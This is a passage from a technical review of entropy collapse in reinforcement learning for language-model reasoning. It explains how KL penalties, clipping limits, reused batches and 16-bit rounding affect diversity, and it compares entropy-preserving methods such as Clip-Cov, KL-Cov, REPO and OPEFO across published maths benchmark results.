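Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R$ the reward, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this optimum is itself often concentrated, so even a perfect algorithm would lose diversity. They start from the ratio between two responses:

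$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

This ratio grows exponentially with the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty weight used in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 12, and a difference of 1 multiplies it by about 70 billion. But if two responses receive the same reward, as all correct answers do under a simple checker, the ratio is the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

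For example, suppose the reference model gives 60% probability to one correct solution, 1% to another, and 39% to a wrong response. At the optimum, the wrong response almost disappears, and the correct solutions have probabilities of about 98.4% and 1.6%. The entropy over whole responses falls from 0.72 to 0.08 nats. Most of this fall comes from the model learning to avoid the wrong response. The second solution remains nearly as hard to find as before, because the first is still 60 times as likely.

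*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero if the reference model does. The two papers use "collapse" differently. A response with a probability of one in a billion is still possible, but training will almost never sample it.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the KL penalty. The usual form, reverse KL, penalises a model for producing responses that the reference model considers unlikely, while forward KL penalises it for no longer producing responses that the reference model considers likely. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends forward KL, having found that after training with GRPO or DAPO, models solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also argues that reverse KL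 favours a few solutions.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward does not make the objective a forward KL divergence. The combined objective has a different optimum, which can also concentrate on a single solution. This objection applies less directly to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which trains the model to match a distribution based on reward instead of penalising its distance from the reference model.

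None of these arguments explains the collapse in Cui and colleagues' main runs, which had no KL penalty. Without one, any distribution over right answers earns the maximum reward, so the objective does not choose between them. The path that training takes still can. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how the ratio between two outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes under an idealised policy gradient:

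$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first receives an update of 0.10 and the second only 0.06. This increases the more likely answer's probability relative to the other's, so the ratio between their updates is even larger at the next step. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

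Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the gap grows exponentially. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the pull weakens as the model improves, because the advantages of both right answers shrink towards zero as the wrong one disappears. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) analysed two equally rewarded tokens and found that the model's initial preference between them grew much more slowly, only about logarithmically over time. With a KL penalty, the preference first overshot and then returned to its starting value. Under the natural policy gradient, it did not change. Equal rewards can therefore lead to lock-in, but the degree depends on the algorithm and the penalty as well as the reward.

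### What the derivation leaves out

The covariance formula describes one small step at one position in a response. Wang and colleagues argue that the first-order approximation is accurate for each step because learning rates are around one in a million. But probabilities and advantages change after every update, so the formula cannot predict final entropy from the start of training. It also holds the preceding text fixed. Policy entropy is an average over text the model writes, so if training leads the model to write more predictable passages, the average falls even if the next-token distributions within those passages stay the same.

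The derivation also treats every logit as a separate adjustable number, although in a real model the same weights produce the logits of all tokens in all contexts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating the exact entropy change in a large model is intractable, so researchers commonly make this simplification.

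Petrenko and colleagues' Theorem 1 partly relaxes it. For an update based on the tokens the model could sample after text $s$, it gives

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\bigl[A(s,a)\,L(s,a')\,u(s,a)^{\top}u(s,a')\bigr].$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two independently sampled tokens, $L$ is a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position, and $u$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. The dot product of the two tokens' gradients measures how much an update that raises one token's log-probability also raises the other's.

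The simplified form assumes that this product is zero for any two different tokens. This leaves an average of $A \cdot L \cdot p$, the same expression that Cui and colleagues obtained from separate logits. The assumption cannot hold exactly, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising one token's probability must lower at least one other's. Even the full theorem covers only updates made at $s$ itself. In practice, updates at thousands of other positions also change the distribution at $s$.

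Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous account of these interactions is an open problem. They argue that effects on single tokens still dominate, because entropy moved in the predicted directions in their experiments with selected tokens. Those experiments show that the theory correctly predicts the direction of entropy change for large groups of tokens, but not that it predicts the size of the change.

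Sharing parameters can also change the kind of collapse. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* analyses two equally rewarded tokens, with a starting model that prefers one in some contexts and the other elsewhere. With separate logits for each context, training strengthens each context's initial preference. With shared parameters, a slight shift towards the same token across contexts can grow, even where the model initially preferred the other one. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model reverses this collapse.

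## How clipping, reused samples and number precision move entropy

The covariance formula describes an update without clipping. Most training runs use clipping, take several updates from each batch of rollouts, and store some numbers at low precision. Each of these choices changes how fast entropy falls, and some combinations make entropy rise.

### The upper and lower clips

The upper clip limits how far a token's probability can rise in a correct rollout, and the lower clip limits how far it can fall in an incorrect one. Both limits are usually 20%.

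Both clips mainly affect rare tokens. A token's probability can't rise by 20% from 0.9, because that would take it to 1.08. For it to fall by 20% from 0.9, the token's logit must drop by about 1.25, compared with only 0.23 for a token with probability 0.01.

The upper clip therefore mostly stops rare tokens in correct rollouts from becoming more likely. That change would have raised entropy, so the upper clip lowers entropy compared with the same update without clipping. The lower clip raises entropy by the same comparison, because it mostly stops rare tokens in incorrect rollouts from becoming less likely, which would have lowered entropy.

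*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified model with a separate logit for every token in every context. The proof requires one token to hold nearly all the probability, which means at least about 98.7% with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and small updates. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had at least 99% probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but these contribute little of the average entropy. Evidence for the uncertain positions has to come from experiments.

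Random rewards make the effect of clipping easier to see. If a coin flip decides each reward, the advantage is unrelated to the token, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy on average. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way with both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell, so the upper clip had a larger effect than the lower one. Loosening the upper clip or tightening the lower one raised entropy, and the opposite changes lowered it. Without an upper clip, entropy rose during training. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with random weights, whose next-token probabilities are almost equal. This supports the idea that the effect depends on a few tokens having most of the probability.

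In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy also fell when clipping was on. They conclude that the covariance formula fails here mainly because it assumes no clipping, and also because it ignores higher-order effects.

Random rewards sometimes improve accuracy too, and researchers disagree about whether clipping is the reason. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping provides no useful learning signal. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same rollouts and random rewards. Accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points in the later checkpoint and 2.9 in the earlier one, so the gain depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

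Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with real rewards and found that, compared with ordinary clipping, removing the upper clip left the model with more entropy and removing the lower clip left it with less. Entropy still fell without the upper clip, because real rewards lower it by themselves.

In their most tightly controlled test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B for one ordinary update, copied the model and the optimizer's internal state, and then applied the next update with neither clip, either one alone, or both. They kept the batch, its order and the random seed the same each time. The lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015. With both clips on, entropy was 0.0009 nats lower than with neither. This is good evidence that the effect also holds in a real network with shared parameters, at least for the update they tested.

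The upper clip also affected the variety of solutions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing it raised average pass@32 on four maths benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while single-try accuracy barely changed, at 38.0% and 38.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because pass@32 varied by almost 3 points between runs and each setting had only three runs.

### A wider upper clip

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, and many later recipes copied the change. In the team's early GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups of rollouts became nearly identical. The tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push the probability of rare tokens towards zero.

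Under the new limit, training on one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0128, compared with 0.012 under the old limit. This small difference compounds over batches. A token that reached the limit in every batch would pass 0.5 after 16 batches under the new limit and 22 under the old one.

With the wider clip, Qwen2.5-32B kept more entropy, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%. This 2-point gain was a small part of the total improvement in *DAPO*, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with all the proposed changes. *DAPO* reports that a slow rise in entropy helped performance, but that very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition.

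A fixed clipping limit stays the same even if entropy rises too far, and Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy grow uncontrollably in some DAPO runs. After each round of sampling, their adaptive version, ADAPO, compares entropy with its starting value. If entropy is too low, ADAPO multiplies the upper limit by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32. If entropy is too high, it multiplies the limit by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.2. The lower limit stays at 0.2.

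In the AppWorld runs compared earlier, entropy rose much less with ADAPO than with DAPO, but ADAPO did not hold it at its starting value. One likely reason is the minimum of 0.2, which lets ADAPO return to ordinary clipping but not push entropy down harder than that.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* instead makes the clipping limits depend on each token's probability, with more room for unlikely tokens and less for likely ones. Entropy rose steadily when the upper limit varied this way and fell steadily when the lower limit did.

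### Why clipping does not prevent collapse

Petrenko and colleagues showed that clipping limits how much entropy can change in one batch, provided that every token's probability stays within the clip range:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \le H_{\text{new}} \le (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}.$$

The bound follows from the concavity of entropy, which means that a mixture of two distributions has at least the weighted average of their entropies. Suppose every token keeps at least 80% of its old probability. The new distribution is then a mixture of 80% of the old one and 20% of some other distribution $q$, so

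$$H(p_{\text{new}}) \ge 0.8\,H(p_{\text{old}}) + 0.2\,H(q) \ge 0.8\,H(p_{\text{old}}).$$

The upper bound follows in the same way with the old and new distributions swapped. If no token's probability grows by more than 20%, the old distribution is a mixture that contains the new one with weight 1/1.2. The old entropy is therefore at least $H(p_{\text{new}})/1.2$, so the new entropy is at most 1.2 times the old.

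Entropy can still collapse under this bound because each new batch resets the limits. If entropy falls by 20% in each batch, only about 11% of it remains after ten batches, and a training run can have hundreds.

Clipping does not guarantee even the bound for a single batch, because it blocks gradients and does not directly restrict probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model samples the more likely one in a correct rollout. Updates could raise that token's probability to 0.99 without reaching the upper clipping limit. The other token's probability would fall to 0.01, and the lower limit would not prevent this because the model did not sample that token. Entropy would fall by 83%, although at normal learning rates this would take many updates.

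Petrenko and colleagues also use the bound to explain why DAPO preserves entropy. When both clipping limits are 0.2, the largest allowed fall followed by the largest allowed rise leaves 96% of the original entropy. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 increases this to 102%. The explanation is incomplete because the bound does not determine how often entropy rises or falls.

### Several updates from one batch

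Sampling rollouts takes time, so developers often make several updates from each batch. They can train on the same rollouts more than once, as Petrenko and colleagues did with GRPO. They can also split the batch into parts and update on each in turn, as *DAPO* did with 16 updates per batch. In both cases, the later updates use rollouts from an older version of the model.

The advantages also become outdated. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were correct, and each correct one had an advantage of +1.73. Suppose the first few updates raise the success rate to 50%. Correct rollouts in a new batch would have an advantage of +1.00, but the remaining updates still use +1.73. Petrenko and colleagues argue that reusing the same advantages over repeated updates amplifies entropy collapse.

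Jin and colleagues tested the number of updates and the clip limits in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with an entropy of about 0.37 nats. They split each batch into parts, so the model did not train on the same rollout twice within a batch. The accuracy figures are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Updates per batch | Lower limit | Upper limit | Entropy after training (nats) | Single-try accuracy | Pass@64 |
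|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 | none | none | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |

With one update per batch, clipping had no effect, but entropy still fell by about two-thirds, so clipping cannot be the only cause of collapse. With four updates per batch, entropy fell to 0.067 nats without clipping and to 0.018 nats with it. This again suggests that, when both limits are 0.2, the upper clip lowers entropy more than the lower clip raises it.

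With the upper clipping limit at 0.28, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates per batch. Extra updates seem to speed up whatever change in entropy is already under way. But four updates per batch also mean four times as many training steps on the same number of rollouts, so part of the effect may come from more training.

The extra updates raised the reward on training problems, but test accuracy rose by less than 1 percentage point and pass@64 fell by about 3 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitting.

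They identified the diversity of the training data as a third influence on entropy. To test this, they compared random subsets of the training problems with less diverse subsets of the same size, selected by clustering. The less diverse subsets led to lower entropy at every size except 5,031 problems. Entropy also fell further as the subsets got smaller. Accuracy fell much less, and a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

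### Rounding to 16 bits

Clipping depends on a ratio of two probabilities, which the software calculates from their logarithms. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software first rounds these logarithms to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. For a token with probability 0.01, the logarithm is about −4.6, and neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart. Rounding both logarithms can change the ratio by up to 3%, so a true ratio of 1.18 might appear as 1.21 and trigger the upper clip.

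Rounding errors in the logarithms are equally likely to be positive or negative, but converting the logarithms back to a ratio biases it slightly upward. An error of +0.03 raises the ratio by 3.05%, while an error of −0.03 lowers it by 2.96%. Ratios therefore reach the upper limit slightly too often and the lower limit slightly too rarely. Both changes reduce entropy, the opposite of what DAPO's wider upper clip is meant to do.

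Petrenko and colleagues measured both changes in a DAPO run, although rounding altered the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. They suggest that very few tokens may be especially important for learning. Their proof explains the direction of the bias better than its strength, because the bias averages less than 0.01% for a token with probability 0.01.

Entropy collapsed when Qwen3-8B was trained on AppWorld using DAPO, but with two corrections it rose rapidly, averaged over three runs. One correction kept the logarithms at full precision. The other switched training to float16, which stores three more bits of precision than bfloat16 and also reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Because both corrections were used together, the result does not show how much the rounding of the ratio contributed by itself.

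As the explanation predicts, rounding the logarithms made no measurable difference to RLOO, which does not depend on clipping. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have been numerical artefacts rather than properties of the algorithms.

They also found a rounding error in the gradients for tokens with probabilities very close to 1. The gradient for a sampled token is proportional to $1-p$, which rounds to zero when $p$ is above about 0.9999999. This affected 30–40% of tokens, many of them formatting or programming syntax. Correcting it mattered much less than the other two changes, because the correct gradients for these tokens are tiny.

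### When entropy rises and reward collapses

Training can also fail while entropy rises. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed low for at least 10 steps. Entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with DAPO, using four updates per batch. The tasks came from two sets of maths problems, NuminaMath and MATH, and from OTT-QA, whose questions require searching through text and tables. The researchers chose clip settings to make collapse likely. The upper clip setting of 9.0 let a token's probability grow to ten times its original value before clipping blocked further increases. Qwen collapsed after about 160 steps on OTT-QA and 200 on NuminaMath. Gemma collapsed after about 360 steps on NuminaMath and 500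 to 600 on MATH.

YSS and colleagues estimated how much each token's update would change entropy, using a first-order formula like the one behind the covariance result. Before collapse, the running total of these estimates followed measured entropy closely, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. They also removed some of the updates to test whether this link was causal.

Removing the updates expected to raise entropy most kept all four runs stable for the length of the experiment. Also removing the updates expected to lower entropy most made all four collapse earlier than with no filtering. The Gemma run on the MATH problems, for example, collapsed after about 250 steps. Filtering out both kinds removed more updates than filtering out only the first kind, so the first filter cannot have worked simply by reducing the amount of training.

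For Qwen on OTT-QA, filtering out updates with an estimated entropy increase above 0.1 (before multiplying by the learning rate) prevented collapse, but raising the threshold to 0.2 only delayed it until about step 700. The overall pattern was the same in two more runs with different random seeds.

These experiments are good evidence that entropy-raising updates contributed to the collapse, but the finding may not apply to ordinary settings. The estimated entropy change is proportional to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With an upper limit of 9.0, the filter therefore also removes extreme updates that a normal clip would have blocked.

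Loose clipping does not always lead to this kind of failure. Park and colleagues removed the upper clip and Jin and colleagues removed both clips, yet entropy still fell when they trained with real rewards. The studies used different models, data and training settings, and none shows which difference determines whether entropy rises or falls.

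## Methods that hold entropy up during reinforcement learning

Widening the upper clip raises entropy only as a side effect and does not limit how far it rises. Researchers have therefore proposed more direct controls, which change the training objective, the tokens that count, the advantages, the balance between updates, or the data and reward.

### An entropy bonus in the objective

The oldest control adds the entropy itself to the objective. Training then maximises

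$$J(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\alpha$ a small weight. Cui and colleagues tried four weights. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. Only 0.005 held it steady.

The gradient helps explain why the weight is so hard to choose. The bonus pushes the logit of token $a$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -p_a\,(\ln p_a + H).$$

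For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy bonus's pushes on their logits are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15. These pushes don't depend on reward, so the bonus lifts the two less likely tokens whether or not they lead to a right answer. In a real vocabulary, it also lifts thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point.

The push also depends on the entropy already there. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the push on the top token is only −0.09. A weight too small to prevent collapse therefore has even less effect afterwards, while one large enough to reverse it pushes harder as entropy recovers. The opposing push from the reward fades as the model solves more prompts, because rollouts in an all-correct group have zero advantage. This probably explains why entropy often grows uncontrollably late in training.

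In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.01 made entropy grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer. The best checkpoint was still more accurate than GRPO's over six maths benchmarks (47.8% against 45.5%). But its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was lower (50.1% against 59.8%), so the extra randomness did not help the model find more solutions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also saw entropy explode late in training with a bonus in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*.

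Computing the entropy bonus exactly also takes extra memory, because the software must store a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position. Petrenko and colleagues had to move to newer chips for the runs that used the bonus with a 32-billion-parameter model.

An adaptive coefficient avoids the fixed weight. The version that Jin and colleagues tested, which comes from the Skywork team, applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target $\delta$:

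$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k < \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \beta & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k < \delta\\ c_k - \beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Jin and colleagues set the target to the starting model's entropy of 0.366 nats. Entropy fell sharply before the coefficient had grown enough to have an effect, then rose again and fluctuated around the target. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO and 43.1% with a target of 0.2 nats. The rule controls only average entropy, so a model could meet the target by varying its wording while still giving the same answer.

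### Restricting the tokens that count

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, leave most of the update alone and restrain a few tokens. Each sampled token $y_i$ gets a score based on the covariance result:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i) = \bigl(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\bigr)\bigl(A_i - \overline{A}\bigr),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov takes the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, picks some at random and removes their gradient. It does this to 0.02% of all tokens, or 200 in a million. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and subtracts a penalty if their probabilities move away from those at sampling:

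$$r_i A_i - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi\bigr).$$

Here $r_i$ is the usual probability ratio and $\beta$ is 1. The penalty applied to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Removing more tokens or raising $\beta$ gives higher entropy. KL-Cov produced the steadier curves. Both methods take a few lines of code and use values the software already has.

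At a policy entropy of 0.3 nats, Clip-Cov restrains rare tokens in wrong rollouts, which the ordinary lower clip also protects. Cui and colleagues instead motivate the methods by the danger of likely tokens with high advantages. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is about minus the policy entropy, so even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above average. With eight rollouts per prompt, an advantage cannot exceed about 2.65. If advantages average zero over the batch, a token in a correct rollout can therefore score at most 0.8, which is too low for Clip-Cov to affect. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.58 scores 2.5.

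On Qwen2.5-32B, the printed average accuracies over seven maths benchmarks were 45.8% for GRPO, 47.2% for the wider upper clip, 50.3% for Clip-Cov and 52.2% for KL-Cov. The plain means of the seven scores are 45.2%, 46.5%, 50.6% and 51.6%, respectively. About two-thirds of KL-Cov's gain over GRPO came from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each. On Qwen2.5-7B, the four averages were within 2 points of each other.

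High-entropy-token training, also called the 80/20 strategy, is a blunter restriction. It multiplies each token's term in the objective by

$$\mathbb{1}[H_t \ge \tau],$$

with the threshold $\tau$ chosen so that only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy pass. The idea is that these are the forks in the reasoning, where the model chooses what to do next, while most of the others complete a word or formula that is already determined.

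Masking out updates at low-entropy positions does not necessarily keep entropy up. Hao and colleagues found that entropy changes most at high-entropy positions, so the mask keeps the updates that raise or lower entropy the most. Liu and colleagues found that the mask gave only limited protection when training data were scarce.

### Rescaling the advantages

REPO (regulated entropy policy optimization), from Petrenko and colleagues, subtracts a term from each token's advantage:

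$$A_{\mathrm{REPO}} = A - \beta\,L,$$

where $L$ is the token's log-probability minus the average at its position. Rare tokens have negative $L$, so a positive $\beta$ favours them. The practical version, REPO-R, makes $\beta$ proportional to the size of the advantage and uses the raw log-probability. The advantage becomes $A(1-\zeta \ln p)$ in a correct rollout and $A(1+\zeta \ln p)$ in a wrong one. With $\zeta = 0.05$, a token with probability 0.01 gets 23% more credit in a correct rollout and 23% less blame in a wrong one. A token with probability 0.99 is almost unaffected.

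A controller adjusts $\zeta$ after each round of sampling. It starts $\zeta$ at 0.001, doubles it if entropy is below entropy's initial value, and halves it if entropy is above that value. When $\zeta$ falls below 0.0001, it changes sign, and the method then pushes entropy down. $\zeta$ cannot exceed 0.05, which it can reach after six doublings.

REPO needs no extra memory because it uses only the probability of the sampled token. Its original form, with one $\beta$ per position, is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus estimated from samples. In theory, its advantage is a less noisy gradient. Petrenko and colleagues compared REPO-R with an ordinary entropy bonus that also had an adaptive coefficient. On the harder AppWorld test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 26% with the adaptive bonus and 25% with REPO-R. The larger model scored 49% with the bonus and 54% with REPO-R, but the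 REPO-R runs had a standard deviation of 6 points. REPO's main advantage over a bonus may therefore be that it uses less memory.

Positive-Advantage Reweighting changes the weight of every token with a positive advantage, rare or not. Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on these tokens by $\lambda$ and update it at each step:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k - 0.05,\ 0,\ 1) & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k < 0.2\\ \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k + 0.05,\ 0,\ 1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

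Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, so at first the model learns only from its wrong rollouts. The rule held entropy near the target of 0.2 nats. Two other versions raised $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule and ended with entropies of 0.05 and 0.33 nats. All three versions were within 1 percentage point of plain GRPO's accuracy.

Some earlier methods give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions, on the theory that this encourages exploration. Hao and colleagues showed that this can instead speed up the loss of entropy, because a larger advantage amplifies whatever change in entropy is already under way, and entropy is falling during most of training. Entropy fell faster with two such methods than with plain GRPO.

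### Balancing the updates

On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), published in May 2026, tries to make the updates that raise entropy cancel those that lower it. It estimates the effect of each sampled token's update from its advantage, its probability and the entropy at its position. Let $P$ be the total of the estimated increases and $N$ the total size of the estimated decreases. The method multiplies the first group of updates by $1+\lambda$ and the second by $1-\lambda$, with

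$$\lambda = \frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

If the decreases add up to 6 and the increases to 4, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and both totals become 4.8. The method has no coefficient to tune. It also has no entropy target, so it can slow a fall in entropy but is not designed to restore entropy the model has already lost.

OPEFO makes one update per batch. In the OPEFO paper's tests, this took 149 seconds per batch, compared with 158 for methods that made eight smaller updates. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO's average accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO with eight updates and 50.1% for GRPO with one update, which is the fairer baseline. The paper's ablation table lists one-update GRPO at 45.5%, but that is the eight-update score from its main results.

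The average $\lambda$ over training was only about 0.001, which means weights of 1.001 and 0.999. An ablation with $\lambda$ fixed at that value scored 49.8%, no better than GRPO with one update. If the balancing explains OPEFO's extra 2.3 points, the gain must come from the steps where $\lambda$ was far from its average.

Hao and colleagues use similar estimates differently. Their method, STEER, multiplies each token's update by

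$$\exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ is the estimated entropy change and the maximum is over the batch. Their setting of $\alpha$ gives the token with the largest change a weight of 0.7 and leaves most others near 1. STEER shrinks large increases as well as large decreases. It therefore slows entropy rather than raising it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.6% when trained with STEER and 44.2% with GRPO, averaged over two runs. Hao and colleagues then removed almost all clipping. An entropy bonus made entropy rise rapidly, and Clip-Cov could not control entropy reliably. With STEER, entropy fell at first and then settled.

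### Changing the data or the reward

Training problems can also affect how quickly a model narrows. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, sort the problems before training. The starting model answers each problem eight times, and the method groups the responses by final answer. Each group $C_i$ has a probability $\hat P(C_i)$, the summed probability of its responses after normalisation. The semantic entropy is

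$$H_{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_i \hat P(C_i)\ln \hat P(C_i).$$

Training runs in two stages, first on problems with low semantic entropy and then on those with high semantic entropy. This order is meant to avoid the abrupt updates that hard problems cause early in training. Sorting 17,000 problems requires 136,000 extra responses. The sorting also counts a problem as easy when the model's answers agree, so a problem on which the model always gives the same wrong answer goes into the easy stage.

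The method, called SENT, also penalises changes at low-entropy tokens, with a stronger penalty where the covariance score is high. Together, the two parts raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 44.0%, compared with 34.9% with GRPO.

When a field has very few training problems, entropy collapses further because the model sees the same prompts repeatedly. Liu and colleagues study this case, and their method, HEAL, mixes 32 problems from the target field with 384 common-sense questions. It chooses common-sense questions that the starting model gets right about half the time and that produce uncertain tokens. A rollout in the target field can also earn 1 extra point if its sequence of token entropies is closer to that of a common-sense rollout than to that of any other rollout from the target field.

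With HEAL, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 41.3% in coding, compared with 34.6% after training on the 32 problems alone and 39.2% after training on 1,000 coding problems. But extra variety did not replace medical knowledge, as Llama-3.2-3B scored 46.4% in medicine with HEAL and 63.9% with 1,000 medical problems. The extra reward also carries a risk, because a wrong response with the favoured entropy pattern receives as much reward as a correct response without it.

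Rewarding rare correct answers more addresses diversity more directly. In the earlier example of two right answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, equal rewards gave the more common answer the larger update. If the rarer answer gets a reward of 1.2 instead of 1, the update is 0.07 for the more common answer and 0.10 for the rarer one, so the gap between their probabilities narrows. In practice, such methods rank the rollouts by probability and give more credit to correct ones with low probability. The danger is that a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess, which the checker cannot detect.

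Another option is to reward pass@k instead of single-try success. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$, then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\bigl[1-(1-s)^k\bigr] = k(1-s)^{k-1}.$$

For $k=8$, this multiplies the usual gradient by 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time and by 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. Training therefore puts less weight on problems the model can already solve, which should slow the loss of entropy on those problems. It does not favour a second correct solution over the first, because both earn the same reward.

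### How the methods rank

The table compares single-try accuracy in five studies, averaged over each study's maths benchmarks. The middle three trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same 17,000 problems.

| Method | Cui and colleagues (32B) | Hao and colleagues (7B) | Jin and colleagues (7B) | OPEFO paper (7B) | Cao and colleagues (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.8% | 44.2% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 34.9% |
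| GRPO, one update per batch | – | – | 44.1% | 50.1% | – |
| Entropy bonus | – | 44.5% | 45.4% (adaptive) | 47.8% | 40.8% |
| Wider upper clip | 47.2% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% | – |
| Clip-Cov | 50.3% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 50.7% | 41.9% |
| KL-Cov | 52.2% | 44.4% | 43.5% | 50.5% | 40.6% |
| High-entropy tokens | – | 44.8% | – | – | 43.0% |
| Study's newest method | – | 48.6% | 45.7% | 52.4% | 44.0% |

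In every study, the team's own method scored highest. KL-Cov scored highest on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 5 points higher than GRPO in one of three tests, about the same in another and 1.5 points lower in the third. Results depended more on the laboratory and settings than on whether Clip-Cov or KL-Cov was used.

The ranking of these methods also changes with the model and the subject. On Qwen2.5-14B, Hao and colleagues measured 41.2% for Clip-Cov and 42.9% for GRPO. In Cao and colleagues' tests, high-entropy-token training did well on the smallest model but performed about as well as GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. In Liu and colleagues' tests with scarce data, KL-Cov was the best of four existing methods in medicine, while high-entropy-token training was the best in physics and coding.

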